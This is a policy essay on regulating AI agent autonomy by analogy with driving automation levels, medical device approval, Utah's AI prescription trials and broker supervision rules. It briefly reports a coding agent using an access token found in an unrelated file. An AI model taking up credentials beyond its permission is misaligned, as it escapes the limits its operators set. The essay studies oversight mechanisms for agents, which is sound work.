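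An agent's permission may also lapse when a firm is least able to cope without it. The agent's record in October is weak evidence of how well it will handle returns after Christmas, so a cautious system would send those refunds to the clerk in the busiest weeks of the year. A retailer that relied on continuous authorisation would still need enough trained staff to take over.

### Registers of agents

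A register gives a regulator a list of agents and someone to contact when one causes harm, but it doesn't by itself limit what the agents do. Oklahoma therefore also requires senior officials to approve the agents on its register.

Defining what a private firm should register is harder. Many agents exist only for the few minutes a task takes, so a busy firm might start thousands a day. A register of individual agents would be useless, while a register of products wouldn't show that one shop lets the agent pay $20 and another lets it pay $2,000. The most practical register would have an entry for each use, such as "issues refunds up to $200 for this retailer", which the firm would update whenever it raised the limit or changed the model. If the model changed monthly, updating the entry would take a few minutes each month.

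One commenter below NIST's post favours licensing agents the way cars are licensed. An unregistered agent would be harder to spot than a car without a number plate, because an agent that uses its owner's password can look like a person. The regulator would therefore have to rely largely on what firms reported. A firm could also avoid registration by describing its agent as ordinary automation, so the legal definition should depend on what the software can do without approval, such as move money or delete records.

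### Approval for named actions

A legislature can name the actions that a person must approve, so that nobody has to measure an agent's autonomy. Oklahoma does this for its agencies' payments, and California does it for health insurers' decisions to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Firms don't need a certificate, and the rule still applies after a model update because it doesn't depend on how well the model performs. An inspector can check the log for a named person's approval.

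The drawback is that the requirement stays the same however good an agent's record is. If an Oklahoma-style rule covered all payments, the retailer would have to keep paying for reviews that cost more than the mistakes they prevent.

A minimum amount below which no review is required would help, but the sensible figure varies between firms. Suppose a review costs $1, the agent makes a mistake in 0.5 per cent of refunds, and the clerk catches 60 per cent of mistakes. A review saves 0.3 per cent of the refund on average, so it pays for itself only on refunds above about $333. For an agent with a 2 per cent error rate, the threshold is about $83. A single threshold for the whole economy would be too strict for some shops and too loose for others. This calculation also includes only the shop's losses. When an insurer's agent could wrongly refuse medical treatment, the patient's potential loss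 can justify a review that costs the insurer more than it saves.

Firms could evade an approval threshold by splitting or relabelling payments. If the law required approval above $100, an agent could send a customer two payments of $90, or call part of the money a "goodwill credit". The threshold should therefore apply to the total value one customer receives over a given period, whatever the firm calls it.

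The law would also have to define approval, because a clerk who clicks "yes" without reading would satisfy a rule that requires only a name in a log. Regulators could instead require firms to report how many planted errors their reviewers catch. If the reviewers did as badly as Anthropic's testers, the state would be forcing firms to pay for a check that rarely works.

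## What do the driving automation levels teach?

Carmakers had to decide who watches an automated system well before anyone sold AI agents. They use a scale from 0 to 5, defined in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued the standard in 2014.

| Level | What the system does | Who watches the road | Who copes if the system can't continue | Where it works |
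|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns the driver or brakes for a moment | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Driver | Driver | Set conditions |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Driver | Driver | Set conditions |
| 3 | All the driving | System | A person, when the system asks | Set conditions |
| 4 | All the driving | System | System | Set conditions |
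| 5 | All the driving | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could go |

Engineers call a feature's conditions of use its *operational design domain*. These conditions can include the type of road, the weather, the light and whether the road has lane markings. The feature works as designed only when all of them hold.

An automation level means little unless you know the conditions the system operates in. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks reached level 4 decades ago because almost nothing unexpected can happen there. A level 3 car on open roads in bad weather needs much better technology, so SAE International warns against treating level 4 as "better" than level 3. Similarly, an agent that resets passwords on its own may be far simpler than one that drafts loan decisions for a person to approve.

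The levels also describe individual features, not whole cars. One car could have level 1 cruise control, a level 3 feature for traffic jams and level 4 valet parking. Similarly, Dayos's agent resets passwords on its own but needs an engineer's approval for repairs.

### The break between levels 2 and 3

At level 2, the driver has to watch the road and step in without a prompt from the car. At level 3, the system monitors the road. The person may look away but must be ready to drive when the system signals, and must react to an obvious fault such as a broken suspension.

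The product also has to do more at level 3. Level 3 and 4 features monitor their own conditions of use and don't operate outside them. At levels 1 and 2, the driver decides whether it is appropriate to switch the feature on.

At Level 3, a person who has stopped following the traffic must take over just when it becomes too difficult for the system. This is known as the *handover problem*. Under J3016, the system should request the takeover early enough for the person to respond appropriately, but the standard gives no number of seconds. Under UN Regulation 157, which has covered automated lane-keeping since 2021, the car must begin a manoeuvre to reduce the risk if the driver doesn't respond, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 280 metres in that time.

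A level 4 car has to be able to reach safety without anyone responding, for example by pulling onto the hard shoulder. It may also delay giving control back to a person who asks for it, because a sudden handover halfway round a tight bend could cause a crash.

Most agents have an easier task, since work such as a refund can wait for a clerk. But the designer still has to decide what the agent does when nobody answers. A level 4 car stops, whereas the version of Claude Code that Anthropic released in July could continue after 60 seconds of silence. Stopping isn't always safe either, because an agent that stops halfway through a network repair may leave the system worse off than before. Its designers therefore need to plan a safe stopping point.

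### The manufacturer chooses the level

The manufacturer assigns the level, sets the conditions of use and tells customers how to use the feature properly. SAE International holds that tests could not conclusively verify a level, because the level expresses what the designers intended. A prototype designed for level 4 therefore remains level 4 even while a test driver supervises it. Similarly, a person who falls asleep at level 3 still has the job of taking over.

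Unlike ExxonMobil's ratings of capability and permission, a J3016 level therefore records the role the designer intended for the person. This could be a problem for Feng and colleagues' autonomy certificates, because an inspector can test whether a product asks for help when it should, but may not be able to tell its level from its behaviour alone.

The standard defines terms but imposes no requirements. A car isn't unsafe just because it falls short of the level 4 definition, and meeting the definition doesn't give it permission to use the roads. SAE International describes the roles it defines as technical, not legal. But the choice of level matters commercially. A manufacturer that calls a feature level 2 leaves its customers to watch the road, so a company that doubts its product has a reason to choose that label.

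### How Britain added a licence

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a government minister, the Secretary of State, decides whether a vehicle may drive itself and authorises it if its features pass a *self-driving test*. The safety principles behind the test must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, according to *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a summary by the barristers' chambers 39 Essex Chambers.

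The authorisation doesn't give the vehicle a number from 0 to 5. It identifies each self-driving feature and specifies three things about it:

- whether somebody must be in the vehicle, ready to take control
- how to switch the feature on and off
- the locations and circumstances in which it may drive itself

Each vehicle also needs an *authorised self-driving entity*, the company that put it forward. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, this may be the manufacturer or the developer, and it remains responsible for keeping the vehicle up to the standard of the test. If the vehicle commits a traffic infraction or no longer passes the test, the government can restrict or withdraw the authorisation. Suspicion of such grounds is enough for a temporary suspension, according to Taylor Wessing, another law firm. Weber and Taneja's scheme also demotes agents quickly, but the deployer's own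 software makes the change.

The person in the seat becomes a *user-in-charge*, someone who is in a position to control the vehicle but isn't controlling it. While the feature is driving, they commit no offence arising from the way the vehicle is driven. This immunity ends if the vehicle signals them to take over and the time allowed runs out. They remain liable as a driver for other matters, such as having insurance. Victims claim from the vehicle's insurer under a 2018 Act, according to CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, so they don't have to wait while the companies argue over fault.

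If a vehicle needs no user-in-charge, the operator must have a licence too. The Act also makes it an offence to misleadingly market driver assistance as self-driving. Much of this still depends on detailed regulations. Carrilho reported on the website Net Zero Compare in September 2026 that the government is aiming to implement the Act fully in 2027.

Germany's 2021 law on driverless vehicles divides the decision differently. A federal authority approves the vehicle, and a state authority approves the area where it will drive. The vehicle's keeper must provide a *technical supervisor*, who can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve a manoeuvre that it proposes when it gets stuck. The keeper resembles the deployer of an agent, and German law leaves the keeper with more of the continuing work than British law does. Approving the area separately would suit agents well, because a sound product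 can still be dangerous when a customer connects it to the wrong system.

American federal regulation relies much more on correcting problems after vehicles are sold. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates defects and can order recalls. But states such as California require permits for driverless cars. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, from July 2026, reports that NHTSA had extended an investigation of Tesla's driving software to 3.2 million vehicles, one step short of a forced recall. UN Regulation 157 is closer to the British model, because a public authority in a country that applies it must approve the system before sale.

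### The Autopilot verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a level 2 system. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. She died, and he was severely injured.

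McGee admitted that he hadn't been looking and that watching the road was his job. According to the background in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the owner's manual restricted Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, to highways and limited-access roads. Yet Tesla let drivers use it on two-lane county roads like this one. In three months, McGee had collected 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and continuing with Autopilot on.

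Before the crash, the car detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither sounded an alarm nor braked. Autopilot disengaged with a visual alert about 1.65 seconds before impact. At that speed, McGee had roughly 45 metres left, which was hardly enough to take control.

In August 2025 the jury put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. The plaintiffs had argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads and checked drivers' attention better. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) interprets the verdict as agreement with both points. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

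The victims, Benavides Leon and Angulo, had never agreed to supervise the car, and that made a large difference to the outcome. Marquette University Law School points out that if McGee had sued Tesla over his own injuries, the same division of fault would have left him with nothing in most American states.

#### What happened next

Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Fortune (2025). After the verdict, it asked the judge to overturn the decision. Carrier Management (2026) reports that she refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict. Tesla then appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If that means three times Tesla's own share of the compensation, the company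 would still owe about $170 million.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other industry groups, argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs wanted Tesla to block Autopilot on unsuitable roads, watch drivers with a camera, and brake for hazards outside the lane. The Chamber replies that these features weren't standard at the time and that more automatic braking could cause other crashes by stopping cars for hazards that aren't there. It fears that manufacturers will drop useful safety features if adding one exposes them to claims for leaving out others.

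The argument about braking is reasonable, but the one about unsuitable roads is weaker. McGee's car already limited cruise control to 45 mph when the car wasn't on a highway or limited-access road, and he had to press the accelerator to go faster. So Tesla had some way to tell the roads apart and used it to limit speed, but not to block Autosteer.

Tesla has a better case on causation. The plaintiffs' own experts accepted that blocking Autopilot on that road wouldn't have stopped McGee from accelerating, and drivers without Autopilot have crashed at the same junction. Nobody can know whether he would have reached for his phone if he had been steering the car himself.

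At level 2, McGee had to watch the road, and the jury held him mainly responsible for failing to. But the level 2 label didn't protect Tesla from a claim that it had let him use the product outside its stated conditions, after a long record of inattention. A vendor of refund agents could face a similar claim if its instructions required a clerk to read every draft but its logs showed clerks approving each one within a second. The verdict is weak authority for such a claim, because one jury reached it by applying one state's law to a fatal crash, and it could be overturned on appeal.

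The case also shows why it matters who controls the records. In October 2025 the judge sanctioned Tesla after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist. An AI vendor may also hold the most detailed log of what an agent did, so a customer or regulator needs a right to see it before a dispute begins.

### Where agents differ from cars

J3016 covers only the task of driving and leaves out decisions about where and when to travel. An AI agent may have to make that kind of decision. If a retailer tells an agent to cut delivery costs, it might renegotiate contracts, change couriers or stop serving remote islands. Each choice needs different limits, so a single level for the whole agent would not suit them all.

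Most cars also encounter the same kinds of signs and junctions, so a regulator can learn a great deal about a model by testing it on ordinary roads. Refund agents work in much more varied settings, because each shop has its own returns policy, fraud problems and payment system.

Crashes are fairly easy to count because they leave wreckage and usually an insurance claim. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a think tank's attempt to apply the British vehicle laws to AI agents, accepts that agents can cause harm that is hard to identify or visible only at scale. Its example is the earnings someone loses by missing out on a job. An applicant may never learn that an agent wrongly rejected them.

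The British benchmark of a careful and competent driver is therefore hard to copy. Regulators have crash statistics for human drivers, but few shops know how many valid refund requests their clerks refuse. A shop would first have to pay someone to recheck a sample of the clerks' decisions.

Agents are easier to judge than self-driving cars in other respects. Americans drive about 80 million miles for every road death. By the calculation used for the retailer's 600 drafts, a new driving system would need roughly 240 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was no more deadly than human drivers. The retailer can collect its 600 drafts in two days. It can also let the agent prepare refunds without paying them, and correct many mistakes the next morning. A car company can simulate a crash but can't undo a real one, so regulators have better reasons to require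 advance approval for cars than for most refunds.

### What to take from the roads

Conditions of use transfer best to AI agents, especially if the product enforces them, as a level 3 car does. A vendor could limit its refund agent to the kinds of goods and payment methods it had tested. The retailer would then add conditions the vendor can't know about, such as keeping the agent from acting alone on returns from a sale with unusual terms. The agent would pass any request that failed either set of conditions to the clerk. A warning in the manual would be much less effective, as McGee's use of Autosteer on a county road showed.

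Naming one company as responsible for each agent would also help, because several firms may build it and each can blame the others. The best candidate is usually the firm that assembles and sells the finished product, since the developer of the underlying model may not know that the refund agent exists and the retailer can't inspect the model. The retailer should still answer for connecting the agent to its money and for the limits it chooses, much as a licensed operator in Britain would answer for running vehicles with nobody in charge. Naming a responsible company wouldn't settle how the firms should share the cost of a particular mistake.

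A clear handover point is also worth copying. Interface suggests that prompts and override features could mark the moment when responsibility returns to the user, provided the user is able to step in. For a refund above $200, the agent would give the clerk the order and the customer's messages, and hold the payment until the clerk decided. The clerk could have two days to review the refund, while a driver may get only ten seconds to understand the road. That removes much of the time pressure, but the clerk may still approve the refund without reading the order or the messages.

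## What do medical device classes teach?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three risk classes by their *intended use*, the purpose the maker sells them for, and by the harm they could do in that use. A maker can't simply pick its device's class the way carmakers assign their own automation levels.

| Class | Example | What the maker must usually show before sale |
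|---|---|---|
| I | Tongue depressor | Nothing about the particular device, though general rules on registration, labelling and manufacturing apply |
| II | Powered wheelchair | That it is as safe and effective as a similar device already on sale, and meets any special rules for its type |
| III | Replacement heart valve | Evidence, normally from clinical trials, that the device itself is safe and effective |

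A new kind of device starts in class III because there is no similar device to compare it with. If its risk is low or moderate, the maker can ask for a *De Novo* classification. The FDA then writes special rules for that type of device and moves it to a lower class, and later makers can compare their products with it.

Medical device classes have no scale for autonomy. But if a maker claims that its software works without a doctor, that claim becomes part of the intended use, and the maker has to support it with evidence.

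### Two ways to grade medical software

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published a grid in 2014 that rates the risk of medical software. The rating depends on how serious the patient's condition is and how far the software's output determines what happens next. Category IV is the highest risk.

| Condition | Output informs a decision | Output drives a decision | Output treats or diagnoses |
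|---|---|---|---|
| Non-serious | I | I | II |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Critical | II | III | IV |

Software that informs a decision gives a doctor background or options. Software that drives a decision might sort patients by urgency. Software in the last column produces output that somebody acts on immediately or soon afterwards.

This grid is closer to an autonomy scale than the FDA's classes are. If a hospital stopped using a program as background reading and started acting on its diagnoses of a serious condition, the program would move from category I to category III, even though the software and the patients were the same. The match isn't exact, because a doctor may still approve a diagnosis in the last column.

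Rule 11 of the EU's medical device regulation classifies software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment by the worst harm that a decision based on that information could cause. Such software is in class IIa by default, class IIb if the decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Some monitoring software has its own classes, and all other software is in class I. An independent *notified body* has to assess products in class IIa or above before sale.

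Some programs examine photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness. The FDA puts them in class II. They belong in category III of the international grid because they detect a serious disease. EU guidance links that position to class IIb, though the wording of Rule 11 could support class III because blindness is irreversible.

### The eye test that needs no doctor

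In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that screens for diabetic retinopathy, to give a result without a doctor interpreting the images. Clinic staff photograph both eyes, and the software recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months. The authorisation covered one camera model and adults with diabetes who had not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. Because no similar product existed, IDx-DR went through the De Novo process.

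Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company, published the trial with his colleagues that year. They recruited 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Staff with no experience of photographing eyes got four hours of training and operated the system themselves. Certified photographers then took more detailed images of the same patients, and specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded those images without seeing the software's result. The comparison covered 819 people:

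| | Software: see a specialist | Software: test again in a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| Mild or none | 65 | 556 | 621 |

The system caught 87.4 per cent of patients with the disease (its *sensitivity*) and correctly cleared 89.5 per cent of those without it (its *specificity*). After adjusting for how they had recruited patients, Abràmoff and his colleagues reported 87.2 and 90.7 per cent. Both results beat the targets they had set in advance, 85 per cent for sensitivity and 82.5 per cent for specificity. However, the margin of error for sensitivity ran from about 82 to 91 per cent, so the true figure could be below the target.

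About a quarter of the trial's patients had the disease. In a clinic where only 10 per cent did, the system would catch about 87 of the 100 cases among 1,000 patients and send about 95 people without the disease to a specialist. Roughly half the referrals would be unnecessary. That is tolerable because a referral leads to an examination, not straight to treatment. The 13 missed patients are the greater worry, since they would be told to come back in a year.

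The retailer in the refund example could copy two features of this trial. Ordinary staff used the system in the kind of place where it would later work, and specialists graded each patient using better evidence than the software had. A clerk's corrections are a much weaker standard than the specialists' grades. For a sample of refunds, the retailer could pay an investigator to check courier and payment records without seeing what the agent had decided.

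Abràmoff also argues that the maker of an autonomous system should be liable for harm caused by its output when a clinic uses it properly and for its authorised purpose, and his company carries malpractice insurance. That liability doesn't extend to cases where a clinic ignores a referral or tests a patient for whom the FDA never authorised the system.

### Approving changes in advance

The FDA's special rules for IDx-DR require the maker to define what size of technical change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A change that large would normally need a new application. Under a 2022 law, a maker can instead submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its original application.

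The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test each one, what result counts as a pass, and what could go wrong. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release those changes without applying again. It can't release a version that fails the tests, and it must submit a new application for any change outside the plan.

For example, the maker of an eye test might want to support a second camera. Its plan could require staff to photograph the same patients with both cameras, and allow the release only if sensitivity and specificity stayed above fixed minimums. The test's intended patients and purpose would stay the same.

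A similar plan could let an agent's vendor release updates without renewing the whole certificate each time. The refund agent's vendor could promise to run every new model on 600 cases, keep the same tools and $200 limit, and release the update only if the model made no more than two errors. By the retailer's earlier calculation, that result would still justify letting the agent pay small refunds on its own.

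It would be harder to make such a plan reliable for the refund agent than for the eye test. The eye test's maker decides what to change in its own software, whereas the refund vendor may get a new general-purpose model from another company, with thousands of behaviours changed for reasons unrelated to refunds. Six hundred accurate drafts wouldn't reveal whether the new model was more likely to use a password it found in an unrelated file, as PocketOS's coding agent did with an access token. The plan would therefore need to test for forbidden actions as well as wrong answers.

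The vendor would also need fresh cases for each update. If it reused the same 600, it could adjust the agent until it passed them without making it better at other refunds. And if the new model failed, the vendor could keep the old one only while its developer still offered it.

### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah became the first American state to let an AI system legally take part in decisions to renew prescriptions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). State law normally reserves these decisions for licensed professionals, but a state AI office can waive such rules for a limited trial. The company Doctronic built the system and runs the service, so it is both vendor and deployer.

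A patient proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine. The system checks a national prescription database and asks the patient about side effects, other drugs and recent changes in health. It then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a doctor.

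#### The terms of promotion

Doctronic's permissions increase in stages, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out. The state later made a similar agreement with Legion Health, whose system renews some psychiatric medicines. The Utah Department of Commerce published that company's pass marks:

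| What doctors review | Doctronic | Legion Health |
|---|---|---|
| Every case, before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 250 requests, with over 98 per cent agreement |
| Every case, afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99 per cent agreement |
| A sample | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month | A random sample each month |

The important increase in autonomy comes after the first 250 requests, because patients can then collect medicine before a doctor has looked at the case. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says Doctronic must also demonstrate "consistent safety" first. Doctronic's agreement lists measures such as how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no pass mark for any of them. Legion, by contrast, can have at most four disagreements in its first 250 requests.

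Even a perfect record over 250 patients is fairly weak evidence. By the method used for the shop's 600 drafts, it shows only that the error rate is probably below 1.2 per cent. If the system made a dangerous mistake with one patient in 1,000, there would be about a 78 per cent chance of seeing none in the first 250 patients. That chance would still be 29 per cent after another 1,000, when doctors start to review only a sample.

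Under the agreement, Doctronic is also expected to keep improving the system during the trial, but the count of patients doesn't restart when the system changes. Fierce Healthcare quotes co-founder Adam Oskowitz as saying the company can "tune the system" to approve more medicines (*Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*). If it did, doctors' reviews of the earlier, more cautious version would be poor evidence about the new one. A change control plan could specify how far the company may loosen the system before it has to repeat the reviews.

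#### Drugs and insurance

Doctronic may not renew controlled drugs, start a new treatment or change an existing one. The original list of 192 permitted medicines leaves out insulin, lithium and warfarin, and the company says it excluded all injectables for safety. But the list includes antidepressants, birth control and two widely used blood thinners, apixaban and rivaroxaban. After safety concerns, the state later removed at least one drug, which treats irregular heartbeats.

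The agreement requires Doctronic to have adequate financial resources, preserves injured people's right to sue, and makes the company cover claims against the state offices involved, but it doesn't require insurance. Doctronic says it has bought a malpractice policy that explicitly covers its AI, Medical Economics (2026) reports. So a patient's protection depends partly on a policy the company chose to buy, and the state's terms set no minimum amount of cover.

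#### What the first results show

In May, the state published results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In the other 9 per cent, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two doctors accepted the renewal in 97 per cent of cases.

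The 97 per cent figure is biased in the system's favour because a second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had objected. That review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A fairer check would also send some of the accepted renewals to another doctor.

At these rates, 1,000 requests would lead to 720 recommended renewals. The first doctor would have wanted more information for about 65 of them, and neither doctor would have accepted about 22 of them. Not all of these would have caused harm, and the state rated the risk in the disagreements it examined as generally mild. But if the two trials measure agreement in the same way, neither 91 nor 97 per cent would meet Legion's pass mark.

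The system passed the remaining 28 per cent of cases to doctors, who thought it had been too cautious in 31 per cent of them. The state welcomed this caution in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The reviewing doctors work for Doctronic, though, and the sample was small. The state has since started an independent review.

About three months after the launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found ways someone might deliberately misuse the system, and there was still no strong evidence that patients benefited (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*).

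#### The doctors object

The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the trial only after it had begun. On 20 April, in a letter listing 11 members, it called for the trial's immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The board argued that each renewal requires reassessing the patient, who may otherwise stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day, mainly because a doctor was still reviewing every decision. That was a good answer to the immediate danger, but it didn't address whether the later stages would be safe.

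The board's chairman, Alan Smith, gave an example to Perrone of the Associated Press (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). A patient on a blood thinner may develop a stomach ulcer, which makes the drug dangerous. The system's questions cover new conditions, but a patient can't report an ulcer that nobody has diagnosed. A doctor who renews a prescription without an examination could miss it too, so the fair comparison is with how doctors actually handle renewals.

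In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence showed they were safe. It pointed out that agreement with doctors doesn't establish safety, since reviewers can trust a machine too readily. The eye trial avoided most of this problem because the specialists never saw the software's answer. Utah could do the same by asking doctors to decide a sample of renewals before they see the system's recommendation.

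About seven months after the launch, Doctronic was still in its first stage, with a doctor approving every renewal. The agreement was to last 12 months from its signing in October 2025 and could be extended once by up to a year. A deadline like this can pressure a regulator to move a system to the next stage without enough evidence, or to end the trial without learning much. For a later trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) starts the 12 months only when the product reaches customers.

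That agreement is with Nolla Health. In October the state approved the company's AI to write first-time acne prescriptions, again with three stages of review by doctors (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Doctronic's terms had ruled out new prescriptions. The Stanford law professor Michelle Mello warned in March that once a health system accepts an AI tool, its vendor may be able to expand it with less scrutiny. The state approved the acne trial before Doctronic had published independent evidence on renewals, though acne treatment may well be a sensible next trial.

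### Is it a device or a doctor?

The FDA regulates medical devices, while the states license the people who practise medicine. Doctronic's executives consider their system part of medical practice, which would leave its regulation to Utah. Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants the trial suspended, cites a *New England Journal of Medicine* article that concludes the chatbot should probably count as a device under federal law. The FDA told Perrone that it had not authorised any AI chatbots, and has indicated it will take a hands-off approach.

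A system that makes decisions can reasonably fall under both kinds of regulation. The eye test's maker had to prove the test was accurate before selling it, but the FDA had little control over which clinics bought it or how they followed up. Utah controls how Doctronic treats patients, including which drugs it may renew and when a doctor must step in, but the state didn't require a trial of renewals before the launch. At that point, the state's evidence was a company study of 500 urgent care cases.

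### How well does the comparison work for agents?

Device classes work best for products with a clear purpose. The refund agent has one, so a regulator could describe its intended use and test the agent for that use. A personal agent such as one of OpenAI's Dots does so many jobs that its vendor could only describe its intended use very broadly, and no single trial would cover all of it.

A regulator could instead classify what an agent does in a particular setting, using something like the international software grid. Drafting a $50 refund for a clerk to approve would be low-risk, and paying it without approval would be only slightly riskier. Refusing someone medical care would rank far higher, even if the same general-purpose model did both jobs. The deployer would have to meet stricter requirements whenever it used an agent for a more serious decision.

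Rules based on intended use can also encourage token supervision. Under American law, some software that makes recommendations to health professionals doesn't count as a medical device if they can independently review the basis for its advice. A company could therefore have a commercial reason to keep a doctor in the process, even one who has no time to read what they approve.

The FDA aims to decide De Novo applications within 150 days, not counting the time makers take to answer its questions, and the standard fee in the 2025 fiscal year was $162,235. A vendor that updated its agent monthly would release about five versions during one review, and the trial might cost far more than the fee. This much time and expense would be excessive for an agent that pays small refunds but reasonable for one that renews prescriptions for blood thinners.

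Approving the product would also leave out much of what makes an agent dangerous. American law generally lets doctors use an authorised device for purposes the FDA never reviewed, and a retailer with an approved refund agent would have similar freedom unless the law limited it. The retailer could connect the agent to a new payment system, raise its limit to $2,000 or let it refuse claims, and the vendor's trial would not have tested the result. Utah's agreement is a better model here because it also limits how the company uses the system.

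## What do the rules on financial delegation teach?

People have long let others trade, invest and pay with their money, so financial law has detailed rules on how much a delegate may do alone. They give more weight to written authority, fixed limits and regular checks while the delegate is at work, whereas medical regulators concentrate on testing a product before sale.

### A broker who doesn't have to ask

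Brokers normally need a customer's agreement to each trade. In a *discretionary account*, the broker may choose the trades, which closely resembles granting autonomy to an AI agent. FINRA, a private body that regulates US brokers under government supervision, sets the conditions for these accounts in *3260. Discretionary Accounts*.

Before a broker may trade at their own discretion, the customer must give a named individual written authority, and the broker's firm must accept the account in writing. Someone at the firm must then promptly approve each discretionary order in writing. The firm must also review the account often for trades that are too large or too frequent for the customer's means.

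Two parties therefore have to agree before the broker gets any discretion, and FINRA doesn't decide how much the broker may trade. The firm approves each order after the broker enters it, so its review is closer to an audit than to an approval prompt. It is still much stricter than the retailer's weekly sample, because a supervisor sees every order, even if the broker has had twenty good years.

The rule doesn't apply if the customer orders a definite amount of a particular security and leaves only the time and price to the broker. That freedom normally ends with the business day. The same distinction could apply to shopping agents. An agent told to buy one model of kettle today at the best price has little to decide, but one told to buy "a good kettle" has to choose the model as well, so that instruction should come with a written limit.

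The authority belongs to a named person, so a colleague who takes over needs a new authorisation. By the same logic, a customer who authorised an agent running one model hasn't obviously authorised the same agent running another. According to *Exercising Discretion*, a law firm's guide, a broker who trades without written authority risks a suspension, a permanent bar or a fine, typically of $2,500 to $10,000.

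### Checks that the customer can't switch off

A trading program can send thousands of orders a minute, far too many for a supervisor to approve in writing. Some brokers also let customers' programs trade on an exchange under the broker's own identifier. The American securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), introduced a rule in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) for all brokers with direct access to an exchange, including those that pass that access on to customers.

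This market access rule, *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the broker to have controls that reject an order before it reaches the market if it would take the customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders with an implausible price or size and orders that look like duplicates.

The broker must keep these checks under its "direct and exclusive control", so a fund that writes its own trading program can't also run the financial checks on it. The broker may hand some of the legal compliance checks to a customer that is a registered broker and knows the final customer better, but the original broker remains responsible for them. The original broker must also review the whole system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the system complies.

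The SEC's rule requires limits but leaves the broker to choose the figures. It applies equally to a simple script and an AI model because it doesn't depend on how a program reaches its decisions.

For the refund agent, the payment company could take the broker's place by enforcing a daily limit that the retailer chooses and that neither the agent nor a vendor's update could change. The shop's small refunds total about $26,700 a day, so a $40,000 cap would leave room for a busy day. If a fault made the agent pay the same customers repeatedly, the shop could still lose just under $40,000 in a day, compared with $50,000 in the earlier example, and genuine refunds would have to wait once the agent reached the cap. A check for duplicate refunds would help more, because it might stop the fault after the first duplicate.

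### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled roughly a tenth of trading in American listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how the firm lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012.

In the days before, Knight had been installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one. That server still held an old function, unused since 2003, which split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them out until it had filled the order. In 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares already traded, and hadn't retested the function. The new code reused the switch that had once turned this function on.

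When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders and didn't stop. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold short about $3.15 billion.

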